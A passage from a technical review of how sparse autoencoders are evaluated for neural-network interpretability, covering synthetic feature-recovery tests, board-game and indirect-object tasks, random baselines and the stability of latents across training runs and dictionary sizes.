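| 0.5 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 20× |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.54 | 0.1 | 24× |
| 1 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 28× |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 34.3 | 10× |

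The autoencoders explained well over 99% of the variance in the data in every setting, but their latents mostly pointed in the wrong directions. The median best cosine was between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with about 0.34 for 256 random directions. The codes were also 10 to 28 times too dense when measured by the share of latents that were active, as in the last column. By number of active latents, the widest autoencoder was about 20 times too dense. Plascencia calls this combination of good reconstruction, wrong directions and dense codes a diffuse phase.

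The paper's conclusion that no latent is close to any feature is slightly too strong. In 44 of the 200 fits, at least one feature had its own latent with a cosine of 0.95 or more, though only 0.42% of features overall had such a match. Most of the matches came from the autoencoders with 512 latents, which also produced the only splits, in five of 20 fits.

The first row of the table, which has no nesting, is the most important. About 123 latents were active on an average input instead of eight, and no feature reached a cosine of 0.90. Nesting therefore can't be what stopped the autoencoders from recovering the features. For the same reason, the absence of merges is poor evidence that nested features are safe from absorption. Testing the effect of nesting requires a setting in which the autoencoder finds independent features, as it did in the four-feature test.

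Raising the nesting fraction also makes half of the features much rarer, because a child that depends on its parent is on in only one input in 1,024. Plascencia acknowledges this and proposes a control that keeps the frequencies equal. The result doesn't depend on the random start, but it may not hold for other feature directions, because all 200 fits share one set.

### Longer training and 3,300 faster fits

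Two more checks make it unlikely that the autoencoders just needed more training. In the setting with the highest median cosine, doubling the updates from 200,000 to 400,000 raised the median only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training from the same 20 starting points on random batches of 4,096 examples, as is usual in practice, gave a median of 0.739 and took about ten minutes instead of ten hours.

That made it practical to run all 165 settings with the faster procedure. None of the 3,300 fits recovered the dictionary or merged features. A third of them had only 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features, which leaves 2,200 fits with enough latents. The best setting had independent features and 512 latents, and only 4.6% of its features had a match. With every pair nested, the best figure was 4.5%. These fits don't formally answer O43, which specifies the slower procedure, but they make a different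 answer unlikely.

### Why independent features failed too

The strict threshold accounts for very few of the missing matches. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.90 would still leave at least 222 of the 256 features unmatched in the average fit.

The plain L1 architecture cannot be the whole explanation either. Choi, Lim and colleagues (*Beyond SAEs*, 2026) trained the same basic kind of autoencoder on 3,072 independent features in 768 dimensions, which is also four features per dimension. Its decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true features under one-to-one matching. About 60 features were active at a time, or 0.08 per dimension, compared with 0.125 in O43's independent setting. This higher density probably made O43 harder. But when every pair in O43 was nested, only about four features were active in 64 dimensions, or 0.06 per dimension, and the median cosine was even lower.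 The child features were rare, which may have cancelled the benefit of having fewer active features.

The difference in reconstructions is more telling. The successful autoencoder in Choi and colleagues' experiment explained only 66% of the variance and used about 67 latents per input, close to the true number. The O43 autoencoders explained nearly all the variance but used far too many latents.

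A rough calculation suggests why. Two latents pointing in opposite directions along each of 64 perpendicular axes, one for positive values and one for negative, can reconstruct every possible input, with half of the 128 latents active at a time. In O43's independent setting, their activations would add up to about 27 per input, compared with 12 for the true code. Even with the largest penalty coefficient, 0.01, the true code would therefore lower the penalty term by only about 0.15.

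An encoder that reads features in a single pass would have a higher loss than that. If it takes the dot product of the input with each true direction, the other active features shift each reading by about 0.54, while the features themselves have strengths between 1 and 2. The errors on the eight active features would add about 1.2 to the loss, even if every other latent were inactive. A dense code can therefore have a lower training loss than the true directions, in which case better optimisation would not help recover them. In the independent setting, 48% of latents were active, close to the half that would be active if they formed opposite pairs, although this doesn't show that the autoencoders had learned such pairs.

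On this account, the penalties were too weak for a one-pass encoder. The Conjecture team saw the same combination of good reconstruction and wrong latents when its penalty was too small. The evidence from O43 is mixed, because the median cosine rose with the penalty up to 0.003 but fell at 0.01. Plascencia suggests that the L1 penalty may have caused the fall by shrinking activations. The experiment included no penalty above 0.01, so it doesn't show whether a much larger one would work.

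The features should be recoverable in principle. Levine's formula gives about $8\ln(256/8)\approx28$ dimensions, times a constant, for reading eight active features out of 256, if the directions are known and the algorithm searches for each code. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that standard encoders are too close to linear to learn the usual sparse coding solutions.

But replacing the encoder after training may be too late. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) kept the dictionaries learned by autoencoders and searched for the best code for each input. This did not close the gap, because the dictionaries were wrong. With the true dictionary, the same search recovered the features almost perfectly at every size they tested. This fits the amortisation gap found on smaller dictionaries, if a poor encoder also causes the decoder to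 learn the wrong dictionary during training.

### Newer methods

The closest later test is from Choi and colleagues in October 2026. Their method, ConSDL, searches for the best code for each input throughout training. It then re-estimates the strengths of the chosen latents without the L1 penalty, to undo the shrinkage that the penalty causes. It also discourages similar directions among latents that are active together. ConSDL recovered nearly all the features in 16 settings, with up to 16 features per dimension and both equal and very unequal frequencies. At 16 features per dimension and equal frequencies, the plain L1 autoencoder's average cosine fell to 0.37 and a TopK autoencoder's to 0.18.

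However, all the features in those 16 settings were independent, so the results don't cover nested features. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of O43 with newer architectures. Better coding might not prevent absorption, since Dorrell's condition rules out separate latents for nested features even with the best codes. Plascencia reports that the MAIS agenda proves merging is optimal for two such features. ConSDL's rule against similar latents wouldn't necessarily help either, because it applies only to latents active on the same input. When absorption is complete, the latent for A is inactive whenever the merged latent is active.

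## Trained networks whose relevant variables are partly known

The artificial data in O43 and SynthSAEBench follow the equation that a sparse autoencoder assumes. Training shapes a network's activations to suit its task, and they may not follow this equation. But some tasks depend on variables that an experimenter can list, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game. This list can replace the missing ground truth, provided the network uses those variables and encodes them in the form the experimenter expects. Otherwise a good autoencoder can get a bad score.

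### Board positions in game-playing networks

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on two networks, one that predicts the next move in Othello and one that does so in chess. Othello players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 grid, the same size as Földiák's images. Both networks have eight layers and 512 dimensions, and both take lists of moves as input, without the board position. The Othello network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and the chess network on 16 million games between people.

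For each game, the team listed properties such as "there is a knight on f3". One property per square and type of piece gives 128 for Othello and 768 for chess. Their first score, coverage, looks for a single latent that matches each property:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_i F_1(z_i,g),$$

where $G$ is the set of properties, and latent $i$ counts as on when its activation exceeds a set fraction of its maximum. The second score, board reconstruction, lets latents work together. For each property, the team collected every latent that was right at least 95% of the time when it was on. On new games, they predicted the property whenever any of these latents was on, and calculated the F1 of the resulting board. The best results were:

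| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes trained on labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An autoencoder can reconstruct the board well and still have poor coverage. Suppose four latents each fire in a different quarter of the positions where White has a disc on d3, and in no other positions. Each latent has perfect precision but a recall of 25%, so the best F1 is 0.4. Together the four latents detect the disc every time, so they score perfectly on board reconstruction. The scores in the table therefore suggest that many latents represent something more specific than one piece on one square, perhaps a common arrangement of several pieces. If the network uses such arrangements,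 an autoencoder that found them would be correct but still have low coverage.

Part of the shortfall on Othello probably comes from the scoring code. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out that the code divides the total by 192 properties but never scores the 64 for empty squares, so coverage cannot exceed 0.667. If the 2024 figures have the same ceiling, correcting for it raises the trained network's score from 0.52 to 0.78 and the random network's from 0.27 to about 0.4. A latent that never switches off would also score about 0.4, because each colour occupies some 27% of the squares on average. The probes' 0.99 is above the ceiling, so it must come from a different calculation.

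There is good evidence that these networks use the board. Legal moves depend on it, and 99.8% of the chess network's predictions are legal. In earlier experiments on Othello, researchers edited the network's representation of the board, and its next move changed accordingly. But this may not hold for other networks, even those trained on the same game. Cao and colleagues describe work by Keyon Vafa and others on an Othello network trained on championship games. The network predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board.

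The scores also depend on how the variables are defined. The autoencoders' latents, like linear readouts of Othello networks, mostly represent discs as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player to move. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used only positions with White to move, in which "my disc" and "white disc" mean the same thing. If they had included Black's turns, a perfect latent for "my disc on d3" would have scored only about 0.5 on "white disc on d3", assuming each player owns the disc equally often. They also acknowledged that their list of variables reflects what researchers expect to find.

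Later work has used the board tests with mixed results. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found little difference between Matryoshka and four other kinds of autoencoder, except that Matryoshka did somewhat worse with 150 or more active latents. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) used the chess coverage score on a network designed to be interpretable from the start. Cao and colleagues compared eight kinds of autoencoder on the Othello network, all with roughly 180 to 260 active latents, and found board reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94. Architecture may not explain the whole range, because five of the autoencoders came from the 2024 collection and the other three were trained differently.

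Cao and colleagues also tested whether latents help detect illegal moves without labels. They measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. A score based on this distance ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time when computed from raw activations, and 75% when computed from the latents of the best autoencoder. Chance is 50%, and a probe trained on labels reached 94%.

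### Names in the indirect-object task

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used an English sentence-completion task in which GPT-2 Small is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. On average, the model assigns the correct name about 27 times the probability of the repeated name.

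In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how the model does this. Some of its attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, detect which name occurs twice. Others pass on a signal to ignore that name, and a third group copies the remaining one. This account suggests three variables: the indirect object (IO), the repeated subject (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos).

Makelov and colleagues used these labels to build a supervised dictionary for each head. It approximates the activation on a prompt $p$ as

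$$a(p)\approx \bar a+u_{\text{IO}}+u_{\text{S}}+u_{\text{Pos}},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation. The vector for "IO = Mary" is the average activation over prompts with Mary as the indirect object, minus $\bar a$. To change Mary to Anna, one subtracts Mary's vector and adds Anna's. These edits had largely the intended effects on the model, which is better evidence that it uses the variables than the accuracy of a probe would be. The choice of variables was important, and the other sets that the team tried did no better.

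They then compared autoencoders with this dictionary in three ways. The first test measured approximation. They replaced the activations of a group of heads with their reconstructions and checked whether the model still preferred the right name. They also kept only what the reconstruction had missed, to see whether it still contained information needed for the task. Basic L1 autoencoders did well when trained on sentences of this type, but not when trained on general web text.

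The test of control allowed for autoencoders that might divide up the information differently. For each edit, an algorithm could remove one active latent and add one from the activation on the desired prompt, whatever those latents seemed to mean. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same next token as when it received the whole desired activation.

With about 100,000 latents, an autoencoder could pass this test without representing the names and their order separately. It could have one latent for every combination of two names and an order, much like a bars network with a unit for every image. Exchanging one latent for another would then make every edit work, but it would replace the entire activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

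Basic L1 autoencoders were clearly worse than the supervised dictionary at control. Gated autoencoders, which decide separately whether a latent is on and how strongly, came close to it. So did TopK autoencoders, especially when the algorithm could choose any latents instead of having to choose them by how well they matched the labels. The TopK autoencoders were also helped by having exactly three active latents, one for each variable, and by being trained only on sentences of this type. Földiák's network was helped in a similar way by its target firing rate.

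To assess interpretability, the team compared each latent with many possible descriptions, such as a single name, a group of names, or a name in a certain position. Many latents matched a description with an F1 above 0.8, so precision and recall were both at least 0.67. But trying many descriptions makes a good match easier to find, and the team called this part exploratory.

Two failures resemble problems seen on artificial data. In one attention head, both names affect the model's answer by a similar amount, but the vectors for the indirect object are slightly longer. At the best settings, autoencoders had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of the indirect objects, but for only 10% of the subjects. When the researchers shrank the indirect-object vectors, the autoencoders found more subjects. The latents can therefore miss a variable that affects the network's answer because another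 variable has longer vectors.

The other apparent failure is that the autoencoders typically split Pos, which has only two values, into ten or more latents, each active on a small group of sentences with no obvious common meaning. Autoencoders trained from different random starts or on different data split it in similar ways more often than chance would predict, so overfitting isn't the whole explanation. Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with points drawn from two round Gaussian clouds. A suitable random dictionary with enough latents had a lower training loss than one with a single latent per cloud, even with unlimited data. A score that requires one latent for each value of Pos would mark such a dictionary wrong, although it is better by the autoencoder's own objective.

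Two smaller experiments on other tasks gave uneven results. In one, GPT-2 Small completed a sentence about something that lasted from one year to a later one. Exchanging two latents gave the intended prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. The other used a small model of children's stories, with TopK autoencoders trained on the stories in general. Even changing eight latents had less effect than the supervised vectors. People want to use autoencoders trained on broad data to study language models, so the good results from specialised training are weaker evidence of how well those autoencoders would work.

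### When a matching latent has no effect

A latent can track a variable closely without matching what the network uses to produce its output. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, looked for such cases in small transformers trained on three artificial languages: correctly matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions, and simple English sentences. Each network has two layers and 128 dimensions, and over 99% of what it generates is grammatical.

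In the arithmetic language, operators come before their operands, so a running count shows when an expression is complete. The count starts at 1. A digit lowers it by 1, an operator with two operands raises it by 1, and an operator with three raises it by 2. The expression ends when the count reaches 0. A network that nearly always stops at the right place must have some equivalent of this count.

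Autoencoders trained on the first layer's output had latents for many such variables. One was active exactly when the count was 1. Others detected deeply nested brackets, matched opening brackets to closing ones, or responded to a single part of speech, such as adjectives. These latents appeared in TopK autoencoders, while L1 autoencoders consistently failed to produce interpretable latents.

The results also depended heavily on how the team rescaled the data. They passed the reconstructions on to the second layer and counted how many of the resulting strings were valid. For TopK autoencoders, the averages over several widths and sparsity levels were:

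| What was rescaled | Brackets | Arithmetic | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.3% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Input | 50.0% | 99.8% | 80.8% |
| Input and decoder vectors, with a learned offset | 3.5% | 69.1% | 50.1% |
| Input and reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

L1 autoencoders averaged 33.3% at best, on arithmetic without rescaling, and no other L1 average was above 7%. These averages include poor settings, so they reflect how easily training goes wrong more than how well a tuned autoencoder would do.

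Menon and colleagues then fixed the count latent at zero, at its largest value, or at the negative of that value while the network completed an expression. If the network relied on this latent, it should have stopped too early or too late, but in all four examples they print, it added the right number of expressions. Changing the adjective latent had essentially no effect on the English network either.

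This doesn't prove that the latent is wrong. The reconstruction also contains other latents, which may carry the same information. The second layer can also attend to earlier tokens and might compute the count from the operators and digits. In that case the first layer does compute the variable and the autoencoder finds it, but the rest of the network doesn't need that copy. The experiment shows that a latent's close match with a necessary variable isn't evidence that the output depends on that latent. In a first attempt to address this, the team added a training term that rewards latents for affecting the output, and often obtained interpretable latents that did.

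### Networks that track probabilities

In the bars problem, each cause is either present or absent, but a network that predicts a sequence often has too little information to determine the source's state. The best it can do is represent a probability for each possible state. Researchers study this with hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and influences the visible symbols. Adam Shai and colleagues showed in 2024 that a linear map can recover these probabilities, called beliefs, from the activations of transformers trained on such sequences.

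Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a small transformer on five independent hidden processes. Each token combines one symbol from every process, which gives $4\times4\times3\times3\times3=432$ possible tokens. As in the bars problem, every observation mixes independent causes. The network predicted the next token correctly 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

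Three of the processes have three hidden states, so a belief about the current state of one of them is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Levinson trained TopK autoencoders with 256 latents and found that individual latents were active in particular regions of these triangles. Scoring the autoencoder by whether it had one latent per state would therefore miss much of what it had learned. Levinson instead grouped latents whose decoder vectors lay close to a common subspace. Five of the six groups each predicted the beliefs about a different process, explaining 31% to 89% of the variance, with an average of 61%.

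However, the autoencoder did mix independent causes to some extent, which a different encoding doesn't explain. One latent was active near the same corner of the triangle for all three of these processes. Since the processes are independent, a latent that represented only one of them should show no preference within the other triangles. The figures also come from the best of many settings, and someone who didn't know the true beliefs might not have chosen that setting.

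Finding beliefs in a network isn't enough to show that it learned them. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a process with four hidden states and varied how informative the symbols were. With the most informative symbols, a linear probe explained 92.5% of the variance in the correct beliefs about the hidden state. But a probe on an untrained network was almost as accurate, and a probe given only the last four symbols was slightly better than either.

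A causal test in X gave clearer evidence. Replacing an activation with one from another sequence changed the output more when the two activations came from different inferred states. This difference was large when the symbols were informative and almost disappeared when they weren't. An autoencoder did not help recover how the states change, but it had only 128 latents and was trained briefly, so the result is weak evidence about autoencoders in general.

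These processes produce strings of arbitrary symbols. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, instead hid a known variable in ordinary prose. Jerpelea pushed Gemma-2-2B's activations along one of eight unrelated directions while it generated text. At each token, the direction had a 5% chance of changing to a neighbouring one on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

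A linear map from the new network's activations explained 49% of the variance in the beliefs of an ideal observer that knows the teacher and the rules of the ring. The map picked the current state correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. The network also arranged the eight states partly in a circle. Jerpelea tried all 2,520 possible circular orders, and the true one fitted best.

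This network would be a useful test for sparse autoencoders, since it processes natural-looking text and contains a variable that the experimenter put there. The test would need a careful scoring rule, because the experimenter created eight separate states, but the network assigns them graded probabilities and represents neighbouring states similarly. An autoencoder with many latents spread around the circle could therefore describe the network better than one with eight separate latents.

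### A language model with known vectors

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided guessing the variables by building a network whose parts already have the form an autoencoder is meant to find. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. In each layer, only the eight most active neurons in a block of 8,192 stay on, so the block's output is exactly a sum of eight known 256-dimensional vectors, each scaled by a non-negative strength. This construction guarantees that the network uses these vectors, but not that they have a clear meaning. In an automated test of neuron descriptions, this network scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary network with the same prediction loss and 0.5 for guessing.

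The team trained a TopK autoencoder on the block's output, with the correct sparsity and number of latents. They also trained a transcoder, which has the same form but predicts the output from the block's *input*. The autoencoder's MMCS with the true vectors was 0.465 and the transcoder's was 0.709, compared with about 0.24 for random vectors. The autoencoder did no better with other sparsity levels or with the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs.

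The autoencoder's low cosine mainly reflects a code that is worse by its own training objective, rather than a different but equally good code that, for example, merges two neurons that always fire together. With sparsity fixed, that objective is essentially the reconstruction error, which the true vectors with the right strengths would reduce to zero. The autoencoder's error was 3.8% of the output's variance, nearly four times the transcoder's.

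Korznikov and colleagues argue that a method learns more faithful features when it has to reproduce a computation and not just its result. The transcoder can also identify the active neurons more easily, because the network selects them using one weighted sum of the input per neuron, and the transcoder can learn the same sums. The autoencoder receives only the sum of eight vectors and has to identify them among 8,192 candidates in a single pass. Levine's formula suggests that a search could do this, given the vectors, with a constant multiple of about 55 dimensions. The amortisation gap may therefore account for much of the difference. This could be tested on the same network with a method that searches for codes throughout training, such as ConSDL.

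## Random baselines and disagreement between runs on language models

Nobody knows the true vectors in an ordinary language model, but researchers can still run controls. They can replace part of the autoencoder, or the whole language model, with random numbers and see whether the scores drop. They can also retrain the autoencoder and see whether it learns the same latents.

### High explained variance with few true features

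In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used artificial data. They placed 3,200 independent features in random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents to match the data.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost nothing, yet all three explained about 67% of the variance. In the earlier experiment by Choi and colleagues, recovery was nearly perfect with a similar explained variance of 66%. Explained variance at this level is therefore a poor indicator of recovery.

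TopK's success is odd because the true number of active features varies between inputs, typically by four or five either way. Unlike BatchTopK, TopK can't adjust how many features it uses for each input. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this stricter limit leaves less room for alternative codes.

In a second test, the features' frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. All four architectures explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common. An autoencoder can miss most of the features here and lose very little reconstruction accuracy, because most features rarely activate. By a rough calculation, the most common 8% of features account for 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%.

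The team also ran the four architectures on SynthSAEBench's 16,384 correlated and nested features. Recovery is the MMCS, which would be about 0.15 for random directions:

| Architecture | Recovery, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 100 | Explained variance, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
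| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

The team takes this to confirm that an autoencoder can reconstruct well and still have poor recovery. BatchTopK is a fair example, with 89% of the variance explained and a recovery of 0.489. But explained variance and recovery rank these eight autoencoders in the same order except for one neighbouring pair. Explained variance was a much worse guide to recovery when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared Matryoshka with matching pursuit. Matryoshka also had the best recovery in their comparison and has the worst here, so I would not attribute either ranking to the architectures alone.

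### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines that can learn only in part:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors stay at random values, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder vector can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

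If a metric measures whether an autoencoder has learned real features, they reasoned, full training should beat all three by a wide margin. They trained on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens. With BatchTopK and 160 active latents, the averages over three seeds (random starting points) were:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
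|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The RAVEL score measures causal editing. On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen autoencoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, while guessing would score 0.5. Some latents in the baselines had descriptions as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

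The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is too strong, because no single baseline does so on every measure in the table. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but is far behind on editing, and the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder. Across two architectures and three model layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds each, a non-significant difference is also weak evidence that two methods perform equally well.

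Chanin repeated this probing test five times on one unchanged autoencoder and estimated that two single scores must differ by 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The frozen decoder's score is only 0.029 lower, so the gap may be noise. The threshold is 0.004 for the version of the test with 113 tasks, so that version would detect smaller differences.

Frozen and trained autoencoders get similar editing scores partly because of how RAVEL is scored. It averages success at changing the intended fact with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On the language model Llama 3 8B, one frozen JumpReLU autoencoder explained none of the variance and had probing accuracy exactly at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. Similar scores on that model are therefore almost no evidence about how good the baseline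 is. On Gemma's layer 12, where the table comes from, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.728, which is far enough above 0.5 to show real success at editing.

How random is a soft-frozen decoder, though? Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature direction has a probability below $10^{-315}$ of lying within reach of any latent. That is correct for an exact match. But a decoder vector at the limit has the form

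$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,u,$$

where $w$ is its random start and $u$ can be any perpendicular direction. It can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with nearly any feature, and the encoder is free to detect that feature as well as it can. The random parts of many vectors can partly cancel while the learned parts add up. In a stricter test with a minimum cosine of 0.95, the learned part can have a length of only 0.31, and editing still scored 0.681. Explained variance was 0.691, compared with 0.430 when the same kind of random vectors could not move at all. A small amount of learning in the decoder evidently goes a long way, so this baseline is weaker evidence against trained autoencoders than its name implies.

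TopK's frozen versions were also competitive on Gemma, and the team concludes that TopK's advantage on artificial data doesn't carry over. I don't think that follows, because if these metrics can't detect whether an autoencoder has recovered the true features, they can't show that TopK failed to recover them. The evidence better supports the team's broader conclusion that the results are a criticism of current evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

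### Autoencoders on random transformers

Another control randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. In a third, they used the models' weights from before training. They also tested the trained model with a new random embedding for each occurrence of a token.

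In the largest model, interpretability scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control with changing embeddings stayed near chance. Trained and randomised models were also often close in explained variance and in the similarity between activations and their reconstructions. In the smallest models, the trained versions scored higher on interpretability.

The kind of latent differed between trained and randomised models. The team measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in randomised models because many latents responded to only one token or a few.

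Such latents may be perfectly correct. Suppose the input is a sparse sum $x=Ds$. A random layer that multiplies it by a matrix $W$ produces

$$Wx=(WD)s,$$

which is a sum with the same sparse code and new directions. If $s$ records which token is present, a latent for that token has found a true cause of the activation. Heap and colleagues make a similar point, that an autoencoder might faithfully describe the simple computation in a random network. They also found in small experiments that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more in transformers. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from training. Their conclusion is that a high average interpretability score isn't enough to show that a latent reflects a learned computation.

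### Tasks that separate trained from random

Other tests do distinguish trained networks from random ones. In the chess experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, autoencoders could reconstruct the board from a trained network but not from one with random weights. A board position depends on the whole list of moves, so a latent that responds only to the current token can't encode it. Heap and colleagues note that language may be easier for a random network, because many meaningful concepts are already rare and tied to particular words.

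*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) gives the autoencoder a more demanding test by using its whole code to find matching items. As a control, the study replaced the trained encoder with a random one that had the same number of latents (131,072) and the same sparsity, and gave rare latents extra weight in both. The trained encoder was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other, a programming task. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The trained encoder led by 0.10 to 0.55 on formal mathematics and by 0.07 to 0.30 on knowledge graphs and terms in different languages.

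The random code was also worse than the model's ordinary activations on every task. This is good evidence that training gives the encoder useful information that width and sparsity alone do not. It doesn't test whether each latent represents one cause, because the score compares whole codes.

### Different seeds

If autoencoders find a network's true features, training twice should give roughly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched latents one to one, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same latent in the other autoencoder, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

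Runs shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,072. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run. Many of these had good descriptions, including one for words typical of legal language that scored 0.91. Agreement between runs rose with longer training but fell with more latents or a larger number of active latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

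Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in other runs, comparing only decoder vectors and using the same cosine threshold of 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable latents activated less often and mostly responded to things like punctuation or word fragments. Switching off stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than switching off unstable ones, even when the team switched off four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity.

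The unstable latents also tended to occupy the same lower-dimensional region in every run. The team reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared almost every time, but the latents for the plane did so only about 25% of the time. The autoencoders found the plane but divided it differently in each run. All 20 features were real, and the team could partly recover them by grouping inputs on which only one unstable latent was active. So an unstable latent can be a poor description of real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show where every unstable latent in a language model comes from.

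Stability also distinguished a trained model from a random one, which interpretability scores had failed to do. Most of the stable latents disappeared on a randomly initialised GPT-2, while the automated descriptions could still score well.

Training on more data increases agreement between sparse autoencoders, but the usual metrics barely improve. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction and probing performance were already close to the reference's after 5 million. Even after 10 billion tokens, however, about 8% of latents in the GPT-2 experiments were still unstable.

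### Different dictionary sizes

Changing the number of latents changes what they represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The team added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and checked whether reconstruction improved. It usually did when the added latent was unlike any in the smaller dictionary, so the smaller autoencoder had missed information. One such latent, for "make sure", had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its closest counterpart. Latents that resembled existing ones usually made reconstruction worse until the team removed the duplicates.

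Some latents in larger dictionaries seemed to combine several latents from smaller ones. To test this, the team trained a second autoencoder on 49,152 decoder vectors. With an average of four latents active per vector, it explained 55% of their variance. If the vectors were random, four of its 2,304 latents would explain only about a tenth of the variance. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others.

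Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can represent each colour and each shape separately, so a blue square activates two latents. A dictionary of nine can represent every combination, so the same square activates one. The larger dictionary is sparser, even though the causes are the six separate features. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

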